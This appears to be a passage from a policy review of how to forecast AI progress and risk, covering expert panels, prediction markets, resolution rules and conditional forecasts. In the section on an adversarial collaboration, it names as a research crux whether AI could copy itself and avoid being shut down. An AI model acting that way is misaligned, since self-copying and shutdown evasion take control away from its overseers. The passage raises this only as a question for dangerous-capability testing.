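Bouchard is right about that, though events have made the scenario easier to judge than Bouchard expected. In the slow scenario, AI still rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems in 2030. But AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem and proved the Riemann hypothesis in the autumn of 2026, so the scenario already looks too slow, at least for mathematics.

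To learn whether the label changed the answers, the institute would have to give randomly chosen respondents a different version. Such effects can be enormous. In a survey the institute published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people gave a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they gave odds of "1 in X" and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. Murphy reasonably considers this a special difficulty with very small probabilities, and says LEAP is running tests of wording.

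### How quickly a round goes out of date

A panel's answers stay fixed until the organiser asks again, and LEAP's survey of April and May 2026 started to go out of date before it closed. Eighteen days after the survey opened, METR published a new result for the length of software task that AI can complete, about twice the starting figure that members had seen. Members who answered in April had different evidence from those who answered in the last few days, and the median combines their answers.

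That jump was unusual. Sarma and colleagues report that a similar METR measure, based on 50% success, doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, the measure would rise 10% in a month and reach 2.4 times its starting value in nine months, the time LEAP waited before first repeating a question. Repeating questions monthly would keep up with the usual trend but would still miss a sudden jump for a few weeks.

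Large surveys stay in use for much longer. Early in 2026, Sarma and colleagues still relied on the autumn 2023 survey of AI researchers as the latest of its size. The survey's median date for machines that beat people at every task had moved 13 years earlier in a single year, after moving only one year in the previous six. The surveyed researchers gave AI an even chance of solving long-standing mathematical problems, such as the Millennium problems, within about 27 years, but AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem after three. A survey in 2025 would probably have given an earlier median date, but nobody can say how much earlier.

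Expert reports have the same weakness. The International AI Safety Report, an annual review by a large group of researchers, came out in January 2025 and needed two interim updates by the end of November.

Forecasts can reverse direction, and an occasional survey can miss the reversal. According to an earlier version of the review by 80,000 Hours, the Metaculus forecast in December 2024 gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2031. By February 2026 that date had moved to 2033. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, the well-known AI forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again at the start of 2026. Someone who asked them only before and after these changes might have concluded that their forecasts had barely changed.

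A daily forecast also includes noise, so readers shouldn't read much into a change of a few months. But a panel could update its forecasts more often without taking much more of its experts' time. LEAP's experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, which had 18 questions in all, or about seven minutes per question. The institute could repeat one important question every month and ask it again whenever a major result appears.

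### When nobody runs the test any more

The Metaculus question on AGI depends partly on two old benchmarks. A system must average at least 90% on MMLU, with no subject below 75%, and solve at least 90% of the programming problems in APPS at the first attempt. *Forecasting AGI*, a review of AGI forecasts from early 2025, found that most of the best models had no published score on either benchmark. Its APPS figure was 22%, from GPT-4, which was already an old model.

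Companies lose interest in a test once it no longer shows differences between their models, so AI may pass a threshold long before anyone checks. The forecasting question would then record the date of the check rather than the date AI passed the threshold. Somebody could fix this cheaply by running the tests. Until then, forecasters have to predict both what AI can do and whether anyone will measure it.

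A measure can also disappear. The AI Digest survey couldn't score its forecasts about persuasion because OpenAI dropped that risk category. Question writers can state in advance whether they will cancel the question or settle it as a no if this happens, and their choice changes the honest forecast. Suppose a forecaster thinks a company has a 40% chance of raising a risk rating if the category survives, and a 25% chance of dropping the category first. The forecast should be 40% if the writer would cancel the question, and 0.75 × 40%, or 30%, if the writer would settle it as a no.

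Cancelling a question is the fairer rule after a change that nobody expected, but it discards the work people put into their forecasts. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten was disappointed when the organisers of a forecasting contest cancelled a 2025 question about AI and a Starbucks order.

An ambiguous deadline can mislead traders. The title of Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* originally said "by 2025", which could mean before the year began or before it ended. The description listed 2025 as a qualifying year, and in July 2024 the title was changed to "by the end of 2025". AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025, so the two readings would have led to different answers. A trader who read only the old title could have predicted the result correctly but still misjudged the payout.

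### Who decides what happened

In open systems, one person or a small staff often decides how a question resolves. Metaculus's administrators judge whether the conversation test in its AGI question was well designed, according to a copy of the question on Longterm Wiki. The Olympiad market was to resolve yes if either Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano, AI researchers who had bet on the subject, acknowledged that AI had succeeded.

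On Manifold, users can write and settle their own markets. The creator of *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* promised to settle it by whether they felt comfortable calling the winning system AGI. The price implied a 76% chance that they would not. This is weak evidence about AGI because the market had only seven traders, who had to predict the creator's opinion as well as the future of the technology.

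Some contracts avoid the need for judgment by settling on a company's announcement. In early 2025 Polymarket put the chance that OpenAI would announce AGI that year at 27%, and Kalshi put it at 24%. Manifold traders gave AGI itself only 14%. The gap makes sense, because a company can announce AGI for publicity or commercial reasons. The announcement contracts were easy to settle, but they measured what OpenAI would say and gave its staff control over the outcome.

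LEAP settles most quantities using published figures, but its members will settle the AGI question by majority vote. A vote by hundreds of people is harder for one person to sway than an administrator's ruling. But the members are also forecasters, and may prefer the answer that makes their earlier forecasts look good. Because each member has little influence on the result, this incentive matters less than whether they agree on what "AGI" means.

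### Paying for forecasts about the distant future

Markets have a further problem with distant dates, because a bet ties up the trader's money until the question resolves. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) gives the example of a contract that costs 50 cents when its true probability is 60%. A buyer can expect to gain 10 cents, or 20%. That is an excellent return if the contract pays out tomorrow, but over five years a bond yielding 4% a year would earn more, about 22%, at much lower risk.

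This discourages trading and biases prices towards 50%. Suppose every trader believes that an AI catastrophe has a 5% chance of happening by the end of 2035, but the price is 10 cents. Betting against it costs 90 cents and returns 95 cents on average. Over nine years, that is a gain of about 0.6% a year, so nobody has a reason to correct the price, and readers would see a risk twice as high as the one traders believe in.

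Maresca cites a study by Lionel Page and Robert Clemen of 1,787 markets on Intrade, an earlier exchange. Prices were fairly well calibrated close to the deadline but significantly biased earlier on, with unlikely events overpriced and likely ones underpriced.

The two largest exchanges now pay interest on money held in contracts. Kalshi began in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025, too recently for anyone to have measured the effect on long questions. Maresca therefore simulated the effect with language models as traders. Half of the simulated markets lasted four days and half lasted two years, and only some in each group paid interest.

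When they earned no interest, traders in two-year markets put only 17% of their wealth into contracts, compared with 75% in four-day markets. Paying interest raised that share to 62% and removed about 83% of the loss of accuracy. The loss was small to begin with, as the longer horizon added a bias of only 0.72 percentage points, compared with the 4.7 to 10.9 points that Page and Clemen had found in real markets.

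The simulation may understate the problem. Maresca gave the traders the same information at both horizons to isolate the effect of waiting, but real traders usually know less about distant events. Language models may also trade more rationally than people, and two years is a short horizon for AI governance questions. In the catastrophe example, 4% interest would raise the return on betting against the event to about 4.6% a year, barely more than a 4% bond pays, and the trader could still lose the whole stake.

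Interest compensates traders for waiting, so the contract still measures the event itself. But the question doesn't settle any sooner, and traders who don't want to wait can sell early. Their profit then depends on what other people will believe in a year or two.

A later panel's vote can settle questions that have no clear outcome, and the organiser can choose the date. The organiser can then reward forecasts about something as vague as the general pace of AI progress. But the vote measures the opinion of future experts, including any mistakes they share. If today's members expect a future panel to call a system AGI too readily, the scoring rule rewards them for predicting that error.

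The future panel may also have different members. LEAP's AGI question runs until 2100, so somebody would have to keep convening a panel for decades, eventually with members who haven't been born yet. The prize is unlikely to influence a forecaster who answers 2050 today.

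## Which method suits which AI governance question

Open forecasting suits a regulator who asks when AI will pass a certain programming test, because the answer will be public within months or a few years and anyone can compete to predict it. A closed expert panel better suits one who asks whether AI might kill millions of people by 2060, because nobody can score that forecast in time to learn from it and some of the evidence could help an attacker.

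The table sorts governance questions into five kinds and suggests an arrangement for each.

| Question | Who may enter | What contributors see | Reward | How answers combine | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term capability that a test can measure | Anyone | The group forecast, after a private first answer | Prizes for accuracy | Median that favours recent forecasts | At any time |
| Hazard that depends on confidential or dangerous knowledge | Vetted people from several fields | Secret evidence and anonymous answers | A fee, plus prizes for predicting test results | A separate median for each field | After each major test |
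| Effect of a policy if adopted | Invited experts, forecasters and people the policy affects | Each other's reasons, after a private first answer | A fee, plus prizes for whatever can be scored | Median of the change each person expects | Before the decision and after adoption |
| Catastrophic risk over decades | Invited people who disagree | Each other's arguments | A fee for the work | A range for each camp, with no single figure | Yearly, or after a major surprise |
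| Development nobody has asked about | Anyone | Other people's ideas, after submitting their own | Prizes for useful new ideas | Editors sort the ideas without averaging them | Always open |

Nobody has tested all these arrangements against the alternatives. RAND's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* compared a Delphi workshop with an online crowd on one technology, the machines that print circuits onto chips. Both groups forecast whether China could make advanced versions by 2026 and by 2030. The Delphi group was slightly more accurate, according to ThinkTankWeekly's summary of the report (2026). Nobody can score the 2030 forecasts yet, so this result rests on very few outcomes at most.

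### When will AI reliably complete eight-hour software tasks?

An organiser first has to replace "reliably" with a measurement, such as METR's measure of task length at 80% success. The best model had reached 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026. LEAP's superforecasters expected models to reach eight hours in 2028, while its experts expected 2030.

Extending the past trend gives an earlier date. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings. If each doubling takes seven months, as on METR's 50% measure, AI would reach eight hours in early 2027, and models released since May might have reached it already. The organiser should therefore ask about longer tasks too. On the same trend, AI would reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, in early 2029.

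Asking what METR's figure will be on a fixed date, such as 30 June 2027, is better than asking when it will pass eight hours. A fixed-date question resolves on schedule, and a forecaster's range shows how likely they think each length is. The rules should specify a substitute test in case METR stops publishing, and how the question resolves if METR's longest tasks become too short to measure new models.

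An open prediction poll suits questions about AI benchmark scores because past scores are public and new ones arrive often. Restricting entry to people with good general forecasting records could make the forecast worse. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt were the best calibrated. Superforecasters on another platform, Hypermind, underestimated progress by the widest margins and were still underestimating it in the second year.

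Modest prizes are safer than a large market because METR's staff and AI company employees may know a result before the public does. The organiser could let those insiders forecast but not win prizes.

The organiser also has to check who controls the test. OpenAI funded the development of the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. Sarma and colleagues report that the mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's performance.

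### Does a model help a novice cause biological harm?

A government can answer part of this question more reliably by running an experiment than by asking people to guess. "Materially helps" could mean that a model doubles the share of novices who complete the three core tasks in Active Site's laboratory trial. The success rate without AI was 6.6%. A trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 13.2% at the usual 5% significance level, and Active Site's had 153 in total. A government would learn more from a larger trial with current models than from another survey about the old ones.

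A closed panel could then estimate what the trial leaves out, such as whether anyone would try, whether they could get the materials, and whether the authorities would stop them. Members would give a probability for each step, assuming the earlier ones had succeeded. Estimating each step separately shows where members disagree, but multiplying the probabilities compounds their errors. If a panel overestimates each of five steps by 50%, its final figure will be more than seven times too high.

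The panel should include virologists, people who teach beginners, AI specialists and superforecasters. The organiser shouldn't rely on one field, because virologists overestimated the novices in the trial and an earlier biological-risk panel underestimated how fast AI would improve. Members could compete for a prize by predicting the next trial's results, but no payment should depend on whether an attack happens.

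The panel's members would need to see tests of unreleased models and discuss which steps usually stop beginners. Publishing that discussion would show an attacker what to work on. The organiser could instead publish the definition of material help, the number of members from each field, and each field's overall estimate. Secrecy makes mistakes harder to catch, so a vetted auditor from outside the organisation would have to check the questions and the results.

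### The Policy Analysis Market

A public market on violent events also needs political support, as the US defence research agency DARPA discovered in 2003. It had funded the Policy Analysis Market. Robin Hanson, who worked on the project, describes it in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*. Traders would have forecast political instability, military activity and economic growth in eight Middle Eastern countries. They could also have bet on combinations of events, such as a US troop withdrawal from Saudi Arabia and its effect on stability there. The organisers had $50,000 to subsidise trading, so they limited each bet to a few tens of dollars.

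The project's website showed a sample trading screen with two examples in its faint background, the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and a missile attack from North Korea. On 28 July 2003 two senators complained that the government planned to let people bet on terrorist attacks. One of them, Ron Wyden, called it a "federal betting parlor on atrocities and terrorism", according to *A Case for Terror Futures?* (2003). The secretary of defence cancelled the programme the next morning, five months before public trading was due to begin.

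Hanson says that the accusation was false and that nobody in Congress asked the team about it. But DARPA had encouraged the misunderstanding. In May it had used a biological attack on Israel as an example when describing the wider programme to Congress. Even its cancellation notice, *FutureMAP Program Canceled* (2003), said the aim was to "predict and thereby prevent terrorist attacks".

Another question in the notice was whether people would keep trading once the authorities used the market to prevent attacks. If a trader bets that an attack will happen and the police then stop it, the trader loses money for giving a useful warning. Forecasts of AI disasters have the same problem. A panel can avoid it by asking what would happen if nobody acted on the warning, though nobody could score the answer.

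A year later, Nextgov's *Is there a future for futures trading?* (2004) concluded that communication and managing people are often harder than the technology. An organiser of AI forecasts should show legislators the planned questions before launch and explain who could profit from each outcome. A panel on biological attacks would be easier to defend than a market, because its members wouldn't earn more if people died.

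### Forecasting the effect of a policy

Sarma and colleagues argue that decision-makers have underused forecasting partly because it rarely shows how their choices would change the outcome. When governments compare policies, they want conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event if another happens, but these forecasts can mislead them even when accurate.

Suppose a safety law halves the risk of a serious AI accident, and governments are more likely to pass it when the danger is high.

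| Situation | Chance that the law passes | Accident risk with the law | Accident risk without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High danger | 80% | 10% | 20% |
| Low danger | 20% | 1% | 2% |

If the two situations are equally likely, the correct forecast is an 8.2% chance of an accident if the law passes and 5.6% if it doesn't. The law appears to cause accidents because governments mostly pass it when accidents are already more likely.

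Market prices can misstate a law's effect even when every trader is well informed, because traders earn money by predicting what will accompany the law rather than what it will cause. A panel can avoid this error by asking members to imagine that the legislature decides by tossing a coin, or to compare passing and rejecting the law at the same level of danger. The organiser should ask each member to estimate the risk with and without the law, then take the median of the differences. If the law passes, only the forecasts that assumed it would pass can be scored, so the members' reasons matter more than usual. If a government introduces a rule in randomly chosen places first, it can measure the effect directly.

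METR and the Forecasting Research Institute have tried conditional questions in a small pilot, with test results as the conditions. They asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters about a threefold acceleration in AI progress before 2029, defined as a two-year period with as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. They measured progress by "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as extra computing power.

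| Median probability of a threefold acceleration | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| With no condition | 20% | 8% |
| If AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The condition reduced the gap from 12 points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters changed their forecasts. This suggests that a test with month-long projects would be worth building. By contrast, neither group thought they would learn much from AI beating people on RE-Bench's day-long tasks, because many of them already expected that to happen by 2027.

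The two groups still disagreed about what rapid progress would do to society. They considered four extreme events, including disasters as severe as COVID-19 and a halving or doubling of world energy use in one year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration didn't close the gap. Some of the disagreement may come from how they interpreted that acceleration, since the experts generally took it to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived, while the superforecasters were split on this. METR calls the results only suggestive because the sample was tiny and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

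### What eight weeks of argument changed

*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of whether people converge on catastrophic risk if they argue for long enough. The test involved 22 people in April and May 2023. Half were "concerned" experts, suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by people in effective altruism. The other half were sceptics: nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The organisers chose people because they disagreed, so neither group's forecast represents experts in general.

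The participants read background material, debated online and met on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. At the start, the median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 25% in the concerned group and 0.10% among the sceptics. By the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. The news contributed to this small change. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts credited the attention that policymakers and the public began paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

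Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. They also largely agreed that powerful AI would arrive. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics expected this in 2450. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many species that died out after more intelligent ones arrived.

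The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to shrink the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 points to 21.5. A government that waits for the two sides to agree will therefore probably wait past 2030. It can still use the cruxes to decide what to test, such as dangerous abilities, which mattered to both groups.

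### Are probabilities of catastrophe too weak for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments shouldn't base policy on these probabilities. They argue that a democratic government owes people a justification when it restricts their freedom, and they see only three ways to justify a probability.

- Past cases: insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from many similar drivers, but nothing resembles human extinction caused by AI.
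- Theory: astronomers can combine physics with the record of small asteroid impacts to estimate the risk of a large one. Nobody has a comparable model of technology and government.
- Personal judgment: in the 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts' forecasts of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. The written reasons were mostly speculation.

They say a good record on other questions doesn't help, because ordinary scoring barely penalizes overestimating tiny risks. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster gets the better Brier score.

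That figure overstates the problem, because Narayanan and Kapoor give the two forecasters different questions. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and about 80,000 questions would be enough. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, about 800 would be enough. But nobody will collect 800 resolved questions about AI disasters, and skill at forecasting other rare events may not carry over. The 2022 tournament doesn't help either, because short-run accuracy there had almost no correlation with views on long-run risk.

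Narayanan and Kapoor also expect estimates of extinction risk to be too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. When billions of lives could be lost, even a 1% guess seems to justify almost any measure, including a halt to AI development. But they accept forecasts of benchmarks and economic effects, where forecasters can build a track record.

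Molly Hickman, a Metaculus employee, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, consider policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible", and readers can interpret "negligible" in many ways. Hickman gives an example in which numbers expose a mistake that the words "very unlikely" could hide. A person puts the risk from AI at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand after an AI-enabled cyberattack that shut down the US power grid for a day, and gives such an attack a 1% chance. These figures can't all be right, because 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, ten times the person's stated risk.

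Hickman also values changes in a forecast over time. The Metaculus probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, about two weeks before the invasion. Those updates were useful, but we can infer little from them about forecasts for 2100, because forecasters had troop movements and diplomatic news to go on and the question resolved within months.

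A reader of the original essay made a stronger objection. If nobody can estimate the risk, the reader argued, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary or would make the danger worse. They answer in part that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to limit people's freedom. That principle is reasonable for a ban but less convincing for a cheap safeguard.

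Governments can often avoid choosing between the estimates. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would remove a tenth of the risk of a disaster that would cost $10 trillion. It is worth buying if the risk is above 0.1%, so somebody who believes the risk is 0.12% and somebody who believes it is 20% should both support it. If the safeguard costs $100 billion, the threshold rises to 10% and only the second person should support it. The policy then depends on which estimate is used, and this is where Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest. The assumption that the safeguard removes a tenth of the risk may be just as uncertain and needs its own evidence.

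### Foretell and its successors

Researchers can also break large questions into small ones that resolve soon. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University tried this on Foretell, a public forecasting site. Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) explain the method in *Future Indices*. They began with three scenarios for 2025, which differed in US–China tensions and the fortunes of the AI industry. They listed trends that would lead to each scenario and chose published figures to represent each trend. For rising tensions, the figures covered trade, visas for Chinese citizens, US public opinion and Chinese military flights into Japanese airspace.

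About 1,000 people, mainly graduate students, had registered to forecast the figures. The organisers compared the crowd's forecast with a projection of past data:

trend departure = gap between forecast and projection / width of the projection's 95% interval.

For example, the crowd expected US–China trade of $505 billion in 2021, which was $142 billion below the projection. Dividing that gap by the width of the interval, $156 billion, gives a departure of 0.9. The average departure across the four measures of tension was 0.6, which favoured the two scenarios in which tensions rose.

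The crowd's trade forecast turned out badly. US Census Bureau figures put trade in goods with China at roughly $650 billion in 2021, close to the simple projection of $647 billion. This was one measure during a pandemic, so it doesn't discredit the method, but it shows why organisers should publish the simple projection next to the crowd's forecast. Policymakers could then see where the crowd expects a departure from the trend, though that expectation may be wrong.

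The choice of scenarios also limited what Foretell could discover. Its organisers left out a future in which tensions fell and the AI industry declined, because experts thought it unlikely. An open call for ideas, with experts refining the best proposals, would help, as the National Research Council recommended in 2010. Editors should keep some ideas that most experts reject.

Foretell joined a larger programme called INFER in January 2022 (Russell, 2022, *Foretell Now Part of INFER Program Supporting U.S. Government Policymaking*). The University of Maryland ran INFER with the software company Cultivate Labs and hoped to add classified government sites, according to RAND. RAND relaunched INFER as the RAND Forecasting Initiative in September 2024, according to its 2024 overview.

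That programme has now closed too. RAND's archive records 3,433 forecasters, 200,901 forecasts and 409 questions, 298 of which were scored. It preserves the outcomes, the crowd's forecasts and the rankings, so researchers could still compare the crowd with simple projections. But its list of preserved material doesn't include the forecasters' 183,752 written explanations, which would be the most useful part for an analyst who wants to know why the crowd was wrong. The platform changed hands twice and shut down within about six years, whereas many AI governance questions run for decades.

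### Triggers for reassessment

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts to build scenarios instead of planning around one date. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and governments could prepare for several AI futures in the same way. The review also recommends concrete triggers for reconsidering a plan, such as AI completing multiweek software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research.

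The same review warns against "trip wires" that set off a policy automatically, because the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. Both pieces of advice can be followed if a trigger starts a government review instead of a policy. Because officials could otherwise ignore the trigger, the government could promise to publish a decision within 60 days, even if the decision is to do nothing.

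Different policies need different triggers. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on what a model can do before its release, because a dangerous ability matters as soon as it exists. They would base help for workers on observed job losses and wages, but build the benefit and retraining systems years earlier. They would continue to fund research and maintain technical expertise whatever the forecasts show. They admit that if the shortest forecasts are right, many of these preparations will come too late.

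### A combined system and its cost

Agachi, Jørgensen and Hickman, in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, combine scenario planning with crowd forecasting, in a collaboration between RAND and Metaculus. Their process has five steps:

1. Agree on the topic, the deadline and who will use the results.
2. Write scenarios and break them into causes, early signs and questions that can resolve.
3. Map the questions and give priority to those whose answers would tell decision-makers most.
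4. Feed the forecasts and reasons back into the scenarios, and rethink them after a surprise.
5. Brief policymakers in time for their planning cycle, then repeat.

An AI governance body could add an open call to collect ideas before anyone writes the scenarios, and a closed group to handle dangerous or confidential questions. It could also add a second panel, whose members disagree about catastrophic risk, to choose the tests most likely to change their minds. Participants in the open poll would not see the closed group's evidence, so if the two groups gave very different answers to the same harmless question, that would show that the secret evidence matters.

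A rough annual budget, partly based on prices from existing projects, might look like this:

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | 50 people at LEAP's rate of $2,000 | $100,000 |
| Panel on catastrophic risk | 20 people for 50 hours at $100 an hour | $100,000 |
| AI forecasts | 200 questions a month at $8 each | $19,200 |
| Accuracy prizes | Open poll | $70,000 |
| Staff | Four people at $150,000 each | $600,000 |

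The total is about $890,000, two-thirds of which pays for people to write questions, check outcomes and brief officials. The total excludes software development, secure premises and laboratory trials, any of which could cost more than the forecasting. A small agency could start with the open poll and join other agencies for the closed group.

### Who should publish what

AI companies should give governments the results of their tests for dangerous abilities before releasing a model. Sarma and colleagues also want them to track how much of their research AI does, in a standard format that they could later share with regulators. Companies should tell the public which outside tests they have paid for or seen in advance.

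**Testing organisations** should publish their funders' names, the dates of planned tests, and scores with margins of error, but keep the test questions secret.

Forecast organisers should publish the exact questions, the first and final answers, each group's median and spread, and a simple trend projection. They should also deposit the forecasts and written reasons with a library or university, so the record survives if the project closes. For biological and other dangerous topics, they should publish the overall estimates but withhold details that could help an attacker.

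Governments should say in advance which decisions a forecast will inform and what result would trigger a review. They should then publish what they decided and why, so that forecasters can learn which questions were useful.
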